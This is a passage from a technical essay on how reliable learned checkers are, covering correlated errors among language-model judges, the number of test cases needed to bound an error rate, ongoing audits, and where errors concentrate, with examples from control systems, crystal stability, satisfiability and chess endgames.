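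That is an improvement for a proof, which one false acceptance can ruin, but it may not be for a monitor, which relies on later verdicts to catch what an earlier one missed. If errors were independent and the false-acceptance rate were 1%, a network checking a system that stays in bad states would wrongly accept two states in a row only once in 10,000 times. But successive states are close together, and a network that accepts one bad state will probably accept its neighbours too.

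### Repeating the check

Independent repetition reduces the error of the Miller–Rabin primality test. A composite number passes each round with probability at most one quarter, so it passes k rounds with probability at most (1/4)^k, which is below one in a million at ten rounds. Repetition also overcomes a low base rate. Only about one in 355 odd numbers of around 1,024 bits is prime, so the odds that a randomly chosen one is prime start at 1:354. Each round it passes multiplies those odds by at least four, and after it passes 15 rounds, the chance that it is composite is below one in a million.

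A trained network supplies its factor of 99 only once, because a rerun just repeats the verdict and so multiplies the odds by one.

A language model used as a checker is a less clear case, because it usually picks its words partly at random, so its verdict can change from run to run. Taking the majority verdict of many calls removes this randomness. In Iyengar's model, each case has its own probability q of passing a single call, and the majority will pass almost every case with q above one half and fail almost every case with q below it. But q may have little to do with whether a case is good. A wrong answer with q = 0.9 passes one call 90% of the time and a majority of nine calls 99.9% of the time.

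Whether repetition helps overall depends on where the wrong answers lie, and Iyengar found it going both ways. The experiment used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges, with each call going to a judge picked at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds slipped from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, and asking again only confirms those. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter while the acceptance of correct ones rose by 7%, so the factor improved by about 40%. (All this concerns repeated checks of one answer. Drawing new answers until one passes gives the judges' errors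 more chances to get through.)

### Asking several different models

If one model repeats its own mistakes, the natural remedy is to ask other models. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of nine checkers, each 99% accurate, would be wrong about once in 80 million cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much majority voting improves accuracy with nine frontier models from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used 1,000 items, with the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The majority vote was right on 72.0%, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation that kept the judges' error patterns, including their different error rates on easy and hard items, but made their errors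 independent, the majority vote was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the actual items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The "two effective votes" come from a formula for the variance of an average. If k votes have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean varies as much as the mean of k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent votes. With k = 9 and Kohli's measured ρ of 0.391, that is 2.18 effective votes. As k grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

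The judges' shared errors can't mainly be reasonable readings of ambiguous items that most annotators read differently. On the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, it had 1.99. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made practically no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

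These judges have far higher error rates than 1%, and correlation is more damaging when errors are rare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If they pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad cases and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both pass is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the rate at which both checkers would err if their errors were independent. For 15 open-weight models judging true and false statements, Gorbett and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.25 between the text verdicts of two models. By the formula, two independent checkers with 1% false-acceptance rates would both pass 0.01% of the bad cases, but with ρ at 0.25 they both pass 0.26%. The second checker therefore cuts false acceptances by a factor of four instead of a hundred. In terms of the earlier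 table, at a base rate of 1%, one acceptance brings the chance that a case is good to 50%. A second acceptance would raise it to 99% if the checkers were independent, but only to about 79% with a correlation of 0.25 in both kinds of error.

The common advice to choose the second model from another family helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. For one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. At error rates this high, correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap, so a higher error rate in the second model can cancel the gain from diversity. At a 1% error rate, nearly all of the overlap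 comes from correlation, so diversity should matter more.

Using better models doesn't seem to reduce correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same in newer models. On RewardBench, three judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families were 91% to 93% accurate, but their error correlation was 0.56, which left only 1.41 effective votes. Ten judges built from small open models had 3.75 effective votes.

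Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes doesn't predict majority-vote accuracy, and that comparison illustrates the problem. The three frontier judges reached 93.3% by majority vote and the ten small ones 60.3%, even though the frontier panel had less independent information. A panel with few effective votes can also be better than any of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, a panel of 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An engineer can only find out whether a new panel will outperform its best member by testing it on labelled cases.

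None of these studies used networks trained on an exact checker's labels. Two such networks trained on the same states would have the same gaps in their data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, but the correlation would have to be measured for each pair.

The most useful measurement for a panel may be how often all its members are wrong at once, because no method of choosing among their answers can then give a correct one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended mathematics and code, estimates from pairwise correlations understate this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

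## How many test cases it takes to establish an error rate

The calculations so far are based on known error rates. In practice, an engineer has to estimate them from a limited number of labelled cases, each of which requires a run of the exact checker.

### No errors in n tests

Suppose a checker makes no errors on n test cases drawn at random. Its error rate may still be above zero, because a checker with error rate p gets through n independent cases without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

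(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If n tests produce no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, since ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Error rate to establish | Tests needed, all without error | dReal's time for cruise control |
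|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 4.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 45 minutes |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7.5 hours |
| one in a million | about 3 million | 31 days |

The 95% confidence level means that a checker whose true error rate is above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

Only bad cases count toward the sample size for a false-acceptance rate. Bounding that rate at 1% takes about 300 bad cases, and if only 1% of cases are bad, a random sample needs about 30,000 cases to include that many.

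Requiring zero errors also often rejects good checkers. A checker with a 0.5% error rate, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Even a checker with a 0.1% error rate fails about one time in four.

### When there are some errors

The Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval for any number of errors k in n tests. At 95% confidence, the upper end is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would. It uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when errors are few. (With no errors, the usual approximation gives an interval of zero width.)

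The neural network of Phan and colleagues falsely accepted 10 of 10,000 states, or 0.10%. The confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so even 10,000 tests leave the rate uncertain by a factor of nearly four. With small samples, the interval is much wider in percentage points. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which monitors safety classifiers for drift, reports an event in 10 of 60 runs, with an interval from 8.3% to 28.5%.

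If only the upper limit matters, the whole 5% chance of a wrong conclusion can be assigned to it. Supporting a claim that the error rate is at most 1% then takes 299 tests with no errors, 473 with one, 628 with two or 1,049 with five. The engineer has to choose the number of tests in advance. Planning 299 tests, seeing one error and extending the run to 473 gives a checker with a 1% error rate two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

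### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Phan and colleagues used it to test whether each classifier's accuracy was at least 99.7% and whether its miss rate was at most 0.2%. The miss rate counts false acceptances as a share of all test states. Half the states were bad, so a miss rate of 0.2% is a false-acceptance rate of 0.4% among bad states.

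No affordable test can separate a miss rate just below 0.2% from one just above it. The test therefore has a margin of 0.1 percentage points on either side, and compares a miss rate of 0.1% with one of 0.3%. It keeps track of how much more probable the results so far would be at 0.1% than at 0.3%. A case without a miss multiplies this ratio by 0.999 ÷ 0.997, or about 1.002. A miss divides it by three. With both error bounds at 1%, the classifier passes when the ratio reaches 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 and fails when it drops to 1/99. If no miss appears, the number of cases needed is

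n = ln 99 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.997) = 4.595 ÷ 0.002004 ≈ 2,293

Phan and colleagues report 2,300 cases for a test with no misses. Each miss adds about 549 cases, which gives totals of 2,843, 3,392 and 3,941 for one, two and three misses. Their published counts of 2,900, 3,400 and 4,000 match these totals rounded up to the next hundred. A test can end in failure much sooner, since five misses in close succession are enough.

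They ran the tests on four of their six systems, leaving out the helicopter and the powertrain, which were clearly below these levels with 20,000 training states. The table shows how many of the four systems each type of classifier passed on.

| Classifier | Accuracy at least 99.7% | Miss rate at most 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, sigmoid units | 4 | 4 |
| Three-layer network, ReLU units | 2 | 3 |
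| One-layer network | 0 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 1 | 2 |
| Support vector machine | 0 | 2 |
| Label of the nearest training state | 0 | 1 |

Only the sigmoid network, the type whose results appear earlier, passed everything. (The nearest-state method's failure on the cruise controller's miss rate may be a misprint, because it is listed at 2,300 cases, exactly where a run without misses would pass.)

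The 48 tests took between 200 and 28,500 cases each, and only three took more than 10,000. A test tends to need more cases when the true rate lies inside the margin, where the 1% error bounds don't apply. The ReLU network passed the accuracy test on the pendulum after 15,500 cases, although its measured accuracy on 10,000 balanced states was 99.63%. So a pass is strong evidence only that accuracy is above 99.6%, or that the miss rate is below 0.3%.

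### What the certificate assumes

A test result applies in use only if the test cases are independent draws from the distribution of cases the checker will receive. Conformal prediction, a way of attaching error guarantees to verdicts, normally needs a similar assumption. Phan and colleagues' certificates apply to balanced samples. The researchers also trained a cruise-control network on a mixture of balanced states and states that the running system visits. Its accuracy on visited states alone was 99.35%, which is below the certified level, although this was not the certified network. Ten thousand consecutive states from one drive provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests, because neighbouring states usually get the same verdict.

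The labels also have to be correct. Suppose 1% of them are wrong. A perfect checker disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 99%. A checker that is right 99% of the time scores 98.02% if its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, because a disagreement occurs whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. But if its errors fall on exactly the cases with wrong labels, it scores 100%, higher than the perfect checker. This can happen because a classifier can learn the mistakes of the oracle that labeled its training data.

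If the errors are independent, about 1,600 test cases are enough to distinguish a score of 98% from one of 99%. But a perfect checker would also score 98% if 2% of the labels were wrong, and adding more test cases wouldn't show whether the checker or the labels were at fault. Telling them apart requires knowing the label error rate.

Wrong labels distort the measured false-acceptance rate even more when bad cases are rare. If 1% of 100,000 cases are bad, and 1% of the labels are wrong among both the good and the bad cases, then 990 bad cases and 990 good ones are labeled "bad". A perfect checker accepts the 990 good ones, so its false-acceptance rate appears to be 50%.

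A more reliable oracle can recheck the disagreements, plus a random sample of the agreements, since shared errors would appear as agreements. This can take many expert reviews. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that widely used machine-learning benchmarks have 3.3% wrong labels on average. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the paper's method needed a median of 603 expert reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. It concentrates reviews where it predicts the most uncertainty, then reweights the results to remove the bias this introduces. A margin of two percentage points is still too wide for judging a checker with a 1% error rate.

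### Very low error rates

Some uses need far lower error rates than any of these. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^−9. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10^10 hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

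They also examined two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The other is to have several separately written versions vote. If each version fails once in 10^5 hours and failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10^10 hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Shared errors cause the same problem for panels of learned checkers.

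Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they run. A learned checker can answer in two milliseconds, but each test also needs a right answer to compare against. Suppose a cruise-control monitor gives ten verdicts a second and may be wrong only once in 10^9 hours. By the rule of three, it needs about 10^14 tests without an error, and dReal would take about three million years to label them.

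The replies mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute how much follows from it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to a similar argument they had made two decades earlier. They still thought that some requirements cannot be shown to be met before operation, but they rejected any universal numerical limit because the limit depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so in their view the doubt is now whether the test oracle can be trusted.

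Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish evidence that a program's failure rate is low from evidence that it has no faults. Proof and careful engineering can support the second claim without billions of tests. But that claim can't be made for a learned checker that has already made errors in testing.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, instead bounds the expected number of accidents over the life of a whole fleet. Suppose the software has N dangerous faults, and each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix and to an accident with probability p_acc. The expected number of accidents is then at most N × p_acc ÷ p_fix, regardless of how often the software fails, provided the fleet stays grounded during each repair. In Bishop's aviation example, there is one fault, p_fix is 0.1 and p_acc is 0.001, so the bound is 0.01 accidents.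 Even if the fleet keeps flying during three-month repairs, the average is about 1.3 accidents per 10^9 hours, although the software was tested only to one failure in 10^4 hours. Bishop acknowledges that early users may bear a higher risk.

The argument is harder to apply to a trained network. It assumes a small number of faults that do not return once fixed, but repeated retraining never eliminated the powertrain network's false acceptances. The part about outside protection applies better, since a false acceptance causes an accident only if all other protections fail.

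### Keeping the estimate current

An error rate estimated before deployment goes out of date when the inputs change. To keep the estimate current, an engineer can run the exact checker on a random sample of the classifier's live verdicts. The checker's slowness matters less here because these audits can happen hours later.

The number of audits needed depends on the error rate to be detected, not on the total number of verdicts. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies this to companies that run language models for customers and may secretly deliver less than they promised. If a company cheats on 10% of requests, and auditing one of those requests detects the cheating 1% of the time, each random audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the company. By the rule of three, about 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of catching it, even if the service handles billions of requests a day.

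The sample must include accepted cases, even though the savings come from not checking them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies the release of changes to language-model systems based on offline evaluations, without an experiment on users. In a simulation where the evaluations stop predicting real outcomes, auditing 40% of the changes released this way detected the failure in 96% of runs. Monitoring only the changes that were already going to an experiment detected it in 1.7% of runs.

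An auditor can check some verdicts more often than others. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, audit every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-check the rest with a small probability γ. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold, and is weighted by 1/γ to account for similar errors that went unchecked. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the auditor is always right, the share of errors that escape audit settles near a chosen target, whatever the distribution of cases.

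This guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because its slack is (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η is the step size for moving the threshold. With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the numerator is 30. A checker with a 1% error rate makes about 100 errors in 10,000 verdicts, so the slack is 30 percentage points. Reducing the slack to 0.3 points takes a million verdicts. For such cases, Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that limits escaped errors as a share of all verdicts, which has a slack of 0.3 points after 10,000 verdicts.

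Continuous auditing also brings back the problem of choosing when to stop. If the true error rate is exactly 1% and an engineer recomputes a 95% interval after every audit, the interval will eventually exclude 1% by chance. Anytime-valid tests avoid this by treating the audits as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 1%. One suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 2.98 when the audited verdict is wrong and by 0.98 when it is right. If the claim is true, the expected wealth never grows, so by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check the wealth after every audit, indefinitely, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the error rate is 3% from the start of monitoring, the alarm usually takes a few hundred audits.

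A long good period shrinks the wealth, so a later deterioration takes longer to detect. Restarting the bets helps, but the 5% then applies to each restart separately. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that restarts its bets with each run of the system. A barrier certificate is a function that supports a safety guarantee as long as its value doesn't rise on average while the system runs. The monitor bets on rises in the value of a learned certificate. It needs no exact checker, and in a test with a robot-control model, evaluating and monitoring the certificate took 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the observed behaviour, but not necessarily that the system is about to become unsafe.

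Auditing a learned checker against an exact one can't reveal that the exact checker's model of the system is out of date, because both checkers can give the same wrong verdicts. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to test the model itself, comparing the range of probabilities it allows for the next state with what the system does. This method detected mismatches faster than earlier monitors in experiments covering 23 environments.

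## Where the remaining errors are found

A 1% error rate is an average over cases. A checker with this rate may fail on one case in five within a small group and almost never outside it. The most closely studied checkers come closer to this pattern than to random error. An engineer who knows which cases produce most of the errors can predict how the rate will change when the mix of cases changes.

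### Near the decision boundary

The exact verdict jumps from "pass" to "fail" at the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the right answer changes. A neural network's output is a continuous function of its input, so it passes through every intermediate value from one side to the other. This need not cause errors, because the output could cross the cutoff of 0.5 exactly on the boundary. But the training cases only show that the crossing should lie somewhere between the nearest good case and the nearest bad one, and its position within that gap depends on the network and the training run.

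A slightly misplaced cutoff can produce a low error rate overall and a high one near the true boundary. Suppose cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 0.5 are bad, and the checker has learned a cutoff of 0.505. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, and all the errors are false acceptances within 0.005 of the true boundary. Among cases within 0.01 of that boundary, the checker gets 25% wrong.

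The gap widens quickly as the number of variables grows. If 20,000 training cases form a regular grid in a unit cube, neighbours are 0.007 apart with two variables, 0.04 apart with three and 0.7 apart with 29. This fits the results of Phan and colleagues, where copying the label of the nearest training state worked well on the two-variable pendulum but badly on the 29-variable helicopter. (It is a rough guide. The same method also worked well on the quadcopter, which has seven variables, presumably because only a few of them decide whether it hits the ground.)

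The oracle's own errors are also concentrated near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. When a state is safe but would become unsafe under a disturbance of size δ, dReal may fail to prove it safe, and a numerical simulator can misjudge a trajectory that only just touches the unsafe region. Some of the disagreements between the classifier and the oracle there may therefore be errors by the oracle.

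### Crystals that are almost stable

Materials scientists search for new crystals by calculating which ones would be stable. They usually do this with density-functional theory (DFT), which uses quantum mechanics to approximate a crystal's energy. The calculations are computationally demanding, and Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) report in *Matbench Discovery* that DFT uses up to 45% of the computing time on one British supercomputer.

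A crystal's formation energy is the energy of making it from its elements. The crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The lowest energies available at each composition form a surface called the convex hull. Stable crystals lie on this surface, and a crystal above it can lower its energy by decomposing.

*A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) showed that learned models predict formation energies well but stability badly. Across 85,014 compounds, formation energies differ from their mean by an average of 0.95 electronvolts (eV) per atom, while distances from the hull, which determine stability, differ from their mean by only 0.12 eV per atom. Four of the five published models that used only the chemical formula had average errors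 of 0.10 to 0.14 eV per atom in predicting the distance from the hull. These errors are small compared with the spread of formation energies but about as large as the spread of distances from the hull.

DFT formation energies also differ from experiment by about 0.1 to 0.2 eV per atom. But DFT's errors for similar compounds tend to have the same sign, so they largely cancel when the compounds are compared, while the learned models' errors hardly cancel. For many reactions, the DFT error that remains is as little as 0.04 eV per atom.

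About 60% of the compounds were unstable, so labeling every compound unstable would have been about 60% accurate. Five of the six formula-based models, including a simple baseline, scored between 58% and 65%, and the sixth scored 76%. As expected, accuracy was lowest near the hull.

(Bartel and colleagues also give "false positive rates" of 25% to 38%, which they describe as the chance that a compound predicted to be stable isn't. That can't be right for every model. Changing a verdict from "unstable" to "stable" gains a correct verdict if the compound is stable and loses one if it isn't, so a model that scores below 60% must be wrong on more than half of its "stable" verdicts. The figures are probably ordinary false-acceptance rates.)

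*Matbench Discovery* repeats the test with newer models and a harder set of crystals. Its 215,488 test crystals come from swapping elements in known structures, and 15.3% of them are stable. In the results of December 2024, the best of 13 models had an average error of 0.036 eV per atom and was 94.1% accurate, but 22.9% of the crystals it classified as stable were unstable. Eight of the models were less accurate than a classifier that labels every crystal unstable, which would be 84.7% accurate. For each of those eight, more than half of the crystals classified as stable were unstable.

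The best model made most of its errors on marginal crystals. Riebesell and colleagues ranked the crystals by how far below the hull each model placed them. Stable crystals were 6.33 times as common in the best model's top 10,000 as in the whole test set, which means that about 97% of those predictions were right. The model classified roughly 37,000 crystals as stable, so about 30% of the remaining 27,000 predictions must have been wrong.

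Riebesell and colleagues call the zone where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull the "triangle of peril". Reducing the average error doesn't necessarily help there. Training one network on slightly distorted copies of its crystals lowered its average error from 0.138 to 0.113 eV per atom, but the share of its "stable" predictions that were correct fell from 43.6% to 39.2%. The retrained network's predictions clustered more tightly around the hull, where a small error is enough to change the classification.

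Errors so close to the boundary may be among the less serious ones. Chemists often consider a compound slightly above the hull worth trying, because DFT is inexact and some crystals persist without being stable. But a difference of 0.1 eV per atom can separate a compound that is easy to make from one that nobody is likely to make.

### Formulas near the satisfiability threshold

Logical formulas have no obvious distance to a boundary, since changing one symbol can reverse the verdict, but their difficulty can be measured. In the standard random test problem, each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and at least one variable must take its listed value. As the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.26, large formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) ran an exact solver on random formulas with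 75 variables and found that the solver needed the most branching decisions near this threshold.

Away from the threshold, a learned checker can do well by counting clauses. If 90% of the formulas with a given number of clauses are satisfiable, always answering "satisfiable" is 90% accurate without any logical reasoning. At the threshold, half the formulas are satisfiable, so this shortcut is right half the time. On a random mixture of formulas, the errors of a checker that relies on it will therefore be concentrated near the threshold.

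In an early experiment, *Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability* (2017) fixed the number of clauses per variable in each of three sets of formulas and made exactly half of each set satisfiable, so the network couldn't use that number to predict the answer. The network was about 70% accurate on the set closest to the threshold, where formulas are hardest for solvers, and about 65% accurate on the other two, so the expected dip at the threshold didn't appear. A likely reason is that balancing fills half of each of the other sets with exceptions, such as formulas that are satisfiable although most others with as many clauses are not.

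The threshold is still a good place to find training cases. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) tested language models on satisfiability problems written as sentences. Models trained on problems near the threshold did better across the whole range of problems than models trained on a looser sample of that range. These are old results from small models, but the shortcut comes from the formulas, so any classifier could use it.

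### Chess networks against exact tables

Chess endgames allow an unusually complete comparison between networks and an exact checker, because endgame tablebases give the correct result, with best play, of every position with up to seven pieces. The networks in these studies choose moves instead of classifying positions, so they are similar to learned checkers but not examples of them. A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

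Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested the networks of two leading chess programs, without their usual search, on 17 types of endgame. Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish's in 1.47% and 1.67%. The rates varied widely between types of endgame.

| Endgame | Correct result | Positions | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
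|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against bare king | win | 21,959 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Rook against rook | draw | 1,892,778 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Rook against pawn | draw | 398,282 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | draw | 410,661 | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Queen against rook | draw | 49,184 | 9.6% | 4.6% |

Rook against pawn and bishop and knight against pawn made up 14% of the drawn positions but produced 43% of Leela's mistakes in them.

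Rarity seems to be part of the explanation. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), an earlier study of Leela, grouped the queen-against-rook positions by the number of moves to checkmate. The network made mistakes more often at distances with fewer positions. Draws, which made up only 3.4% of these positions, had an error rate of 2.0%, compared with 0.15% for wins. However, these are counts of positions in the tables, not in the games the network learned from. Haque and colleagues left a count of the training games for later work, so the link to scarce training data is still a conjecture.

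Letting the program look ahead with 400 simulations per move cut the number of mistakes in this endgame from 4,011 to 46. The remaining 46 were all in positions where mate was far off. Looking ahead takes little computation in chess because the rules are exact and quick to apply.

### Hard questions and strong generators

When one language model checks another's answers, its errors depend on the question and on which model wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each generator answered each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured how easy a problem was by the average success rate of all 15 generators. Each verifier then judged eight answers per problem from every generator, half of them correct where possible,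 without seeing the reference answer.

Difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o, used as a verifier, rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for such mistakes, and it found them in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

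A verifier that accepts answers when they match its own can do worse than guessing. If it always gets a three-option multiple-choice question wrong, it never accepts the right option, but it accepts a wrong option half the time, when the generator picked the same one. Its Youden index J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found verifiers that scored below chance on hard reasoning problems with few options.

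Some of the 49.0% may not be real errors. The study counts an answer as correct if the final result matches the reference, but it instructs the verifier to identify any mistakes in the response. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who read solutions step by step found correct final answers based on flawed reasoning in every model and benchmark examined. A verifier that rejects such a solution is arguably right. If these solutions are more common on hard problems, which seems plausible, the true rate of false rejections on those problems is somewhat lower than measured.

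False acceptances depended more on the generator. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer, so the stronger model's errors weren't simply on harder problems. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, an acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 3.1 for the weak generator and 1.2 for the strong one.

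Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each generator makes. Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never reach an answer. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its wrong solution reads well. The same pattern appears in Iyengar's unit tests, which check programs without examining their code and passed far more of GPT-4o's wrong programs than Vicuna's.

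Verifiers that were better at solving the problems weren't reliably better at checking answers. On mathematics problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy (the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones) of about 70%. Versions that reason at length before answering caught errors better on easier problems, but they also caught fewer errors from strong generators. Models have improved greatly since, so the rates are out of date, but the dependence on the generator matters more because generators have improved too.

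### When the mix of cases changes

If errors are concentrated, the overall error rate depends on how often the difficult cases come up. Let group i make up a share wᵢ of the cases and have an error rate eᵢ. Then

overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Suppose a checker is wrong on 20% of the cases near the boundary and on 0.1% of the others. The same checker then has these error rates:

| Share of cases near the boundary | Overall error rate |
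|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 4.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 10% |

An engineer who measures a 1% error rate on a test set with 4.5% of its cases near the boundary will see four times as many errors if that share rises to 20%, even though the checker hasn't changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the right verdict for each input stays the same.

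Real shifts can be this large. The cruise-control network of Phan and colleagues made about 17 times as many errors on states from running systems as on uniformly chosen ones, although its training data had also changed. Hand-written programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference are a cleaner example because they have no training data. Gupta and Joshi report that such programs rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where the same answer can be written in more ways.

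A false-acceptance rate measured in a test holds in use only if the bad cases in use resemble those in the test, so putting a new base rate into Bayes' rule isn't enough in these cases. In materials screening, both the base rate and the kind of bad case can change. About 40% of the compounds in Bartel and colleagues' data were stable, but they estimate that the share among all conceivable materials is several orders of magnitude lower. If 1% of compounds were stable, and a model accepted all of those and 25% of the unstable ones, only about 4% of the compounds it accepted would be stable.

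An engineer who knows each group's error rate can put the new shares into the formula and predict the new overall rate. No mix of the same groups can have a higher error rate than the worst group. For Leela's network on drawn endgames, that limit is 4.6%, or about four times the average. The prediction fails if the cases within a group change, or if a group appears that the test didn't contain.

Riebesell and colleagues therefore recommend generating test cases with the same procedure that will generate the real ones. Their test crystals came from five rounds of element swaps, and stable crystals from each round were the starting points for the next. Later rounds are further from the training data on average, so comparing error rates across rounds shows how quickly a model's accuracy falls as a search moves away from that data.

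### How to look for concentrated errors

The most direct method is to measure the error rate at different distances from the boundary. In materials screening, the oracle supplies the distance along with the verdict. An oracle that answers only yes or no can still locate the boundary when the inputs are continuous. The engineer takes one good case and one bad case, checks the point halfway between them, and keeps the half whose ends have different verdicts. Ten checks narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length, which for the cruise controller takes dReal about nine seconds. The engineer can then test the learned checker at chosen distances on either side. (The network's own output is a cheaper guide, and some systems withhold verdicts when it is close to the cutoff. But it indicates closeness to the learned boundary, so it gives no warning where that boundary is far from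 the true one.)

For problems without a natural distance, an engineer can use difficulty instead. Possible measures are the exact solver's running time, the number of clauses per variable, or the average success rate of several models, which Zhou and colleagues used. They found the same trends when they repeated their analysis with an estimate that needs no correct answers. An engineer can use such an estimate on live cases as well as test cases.

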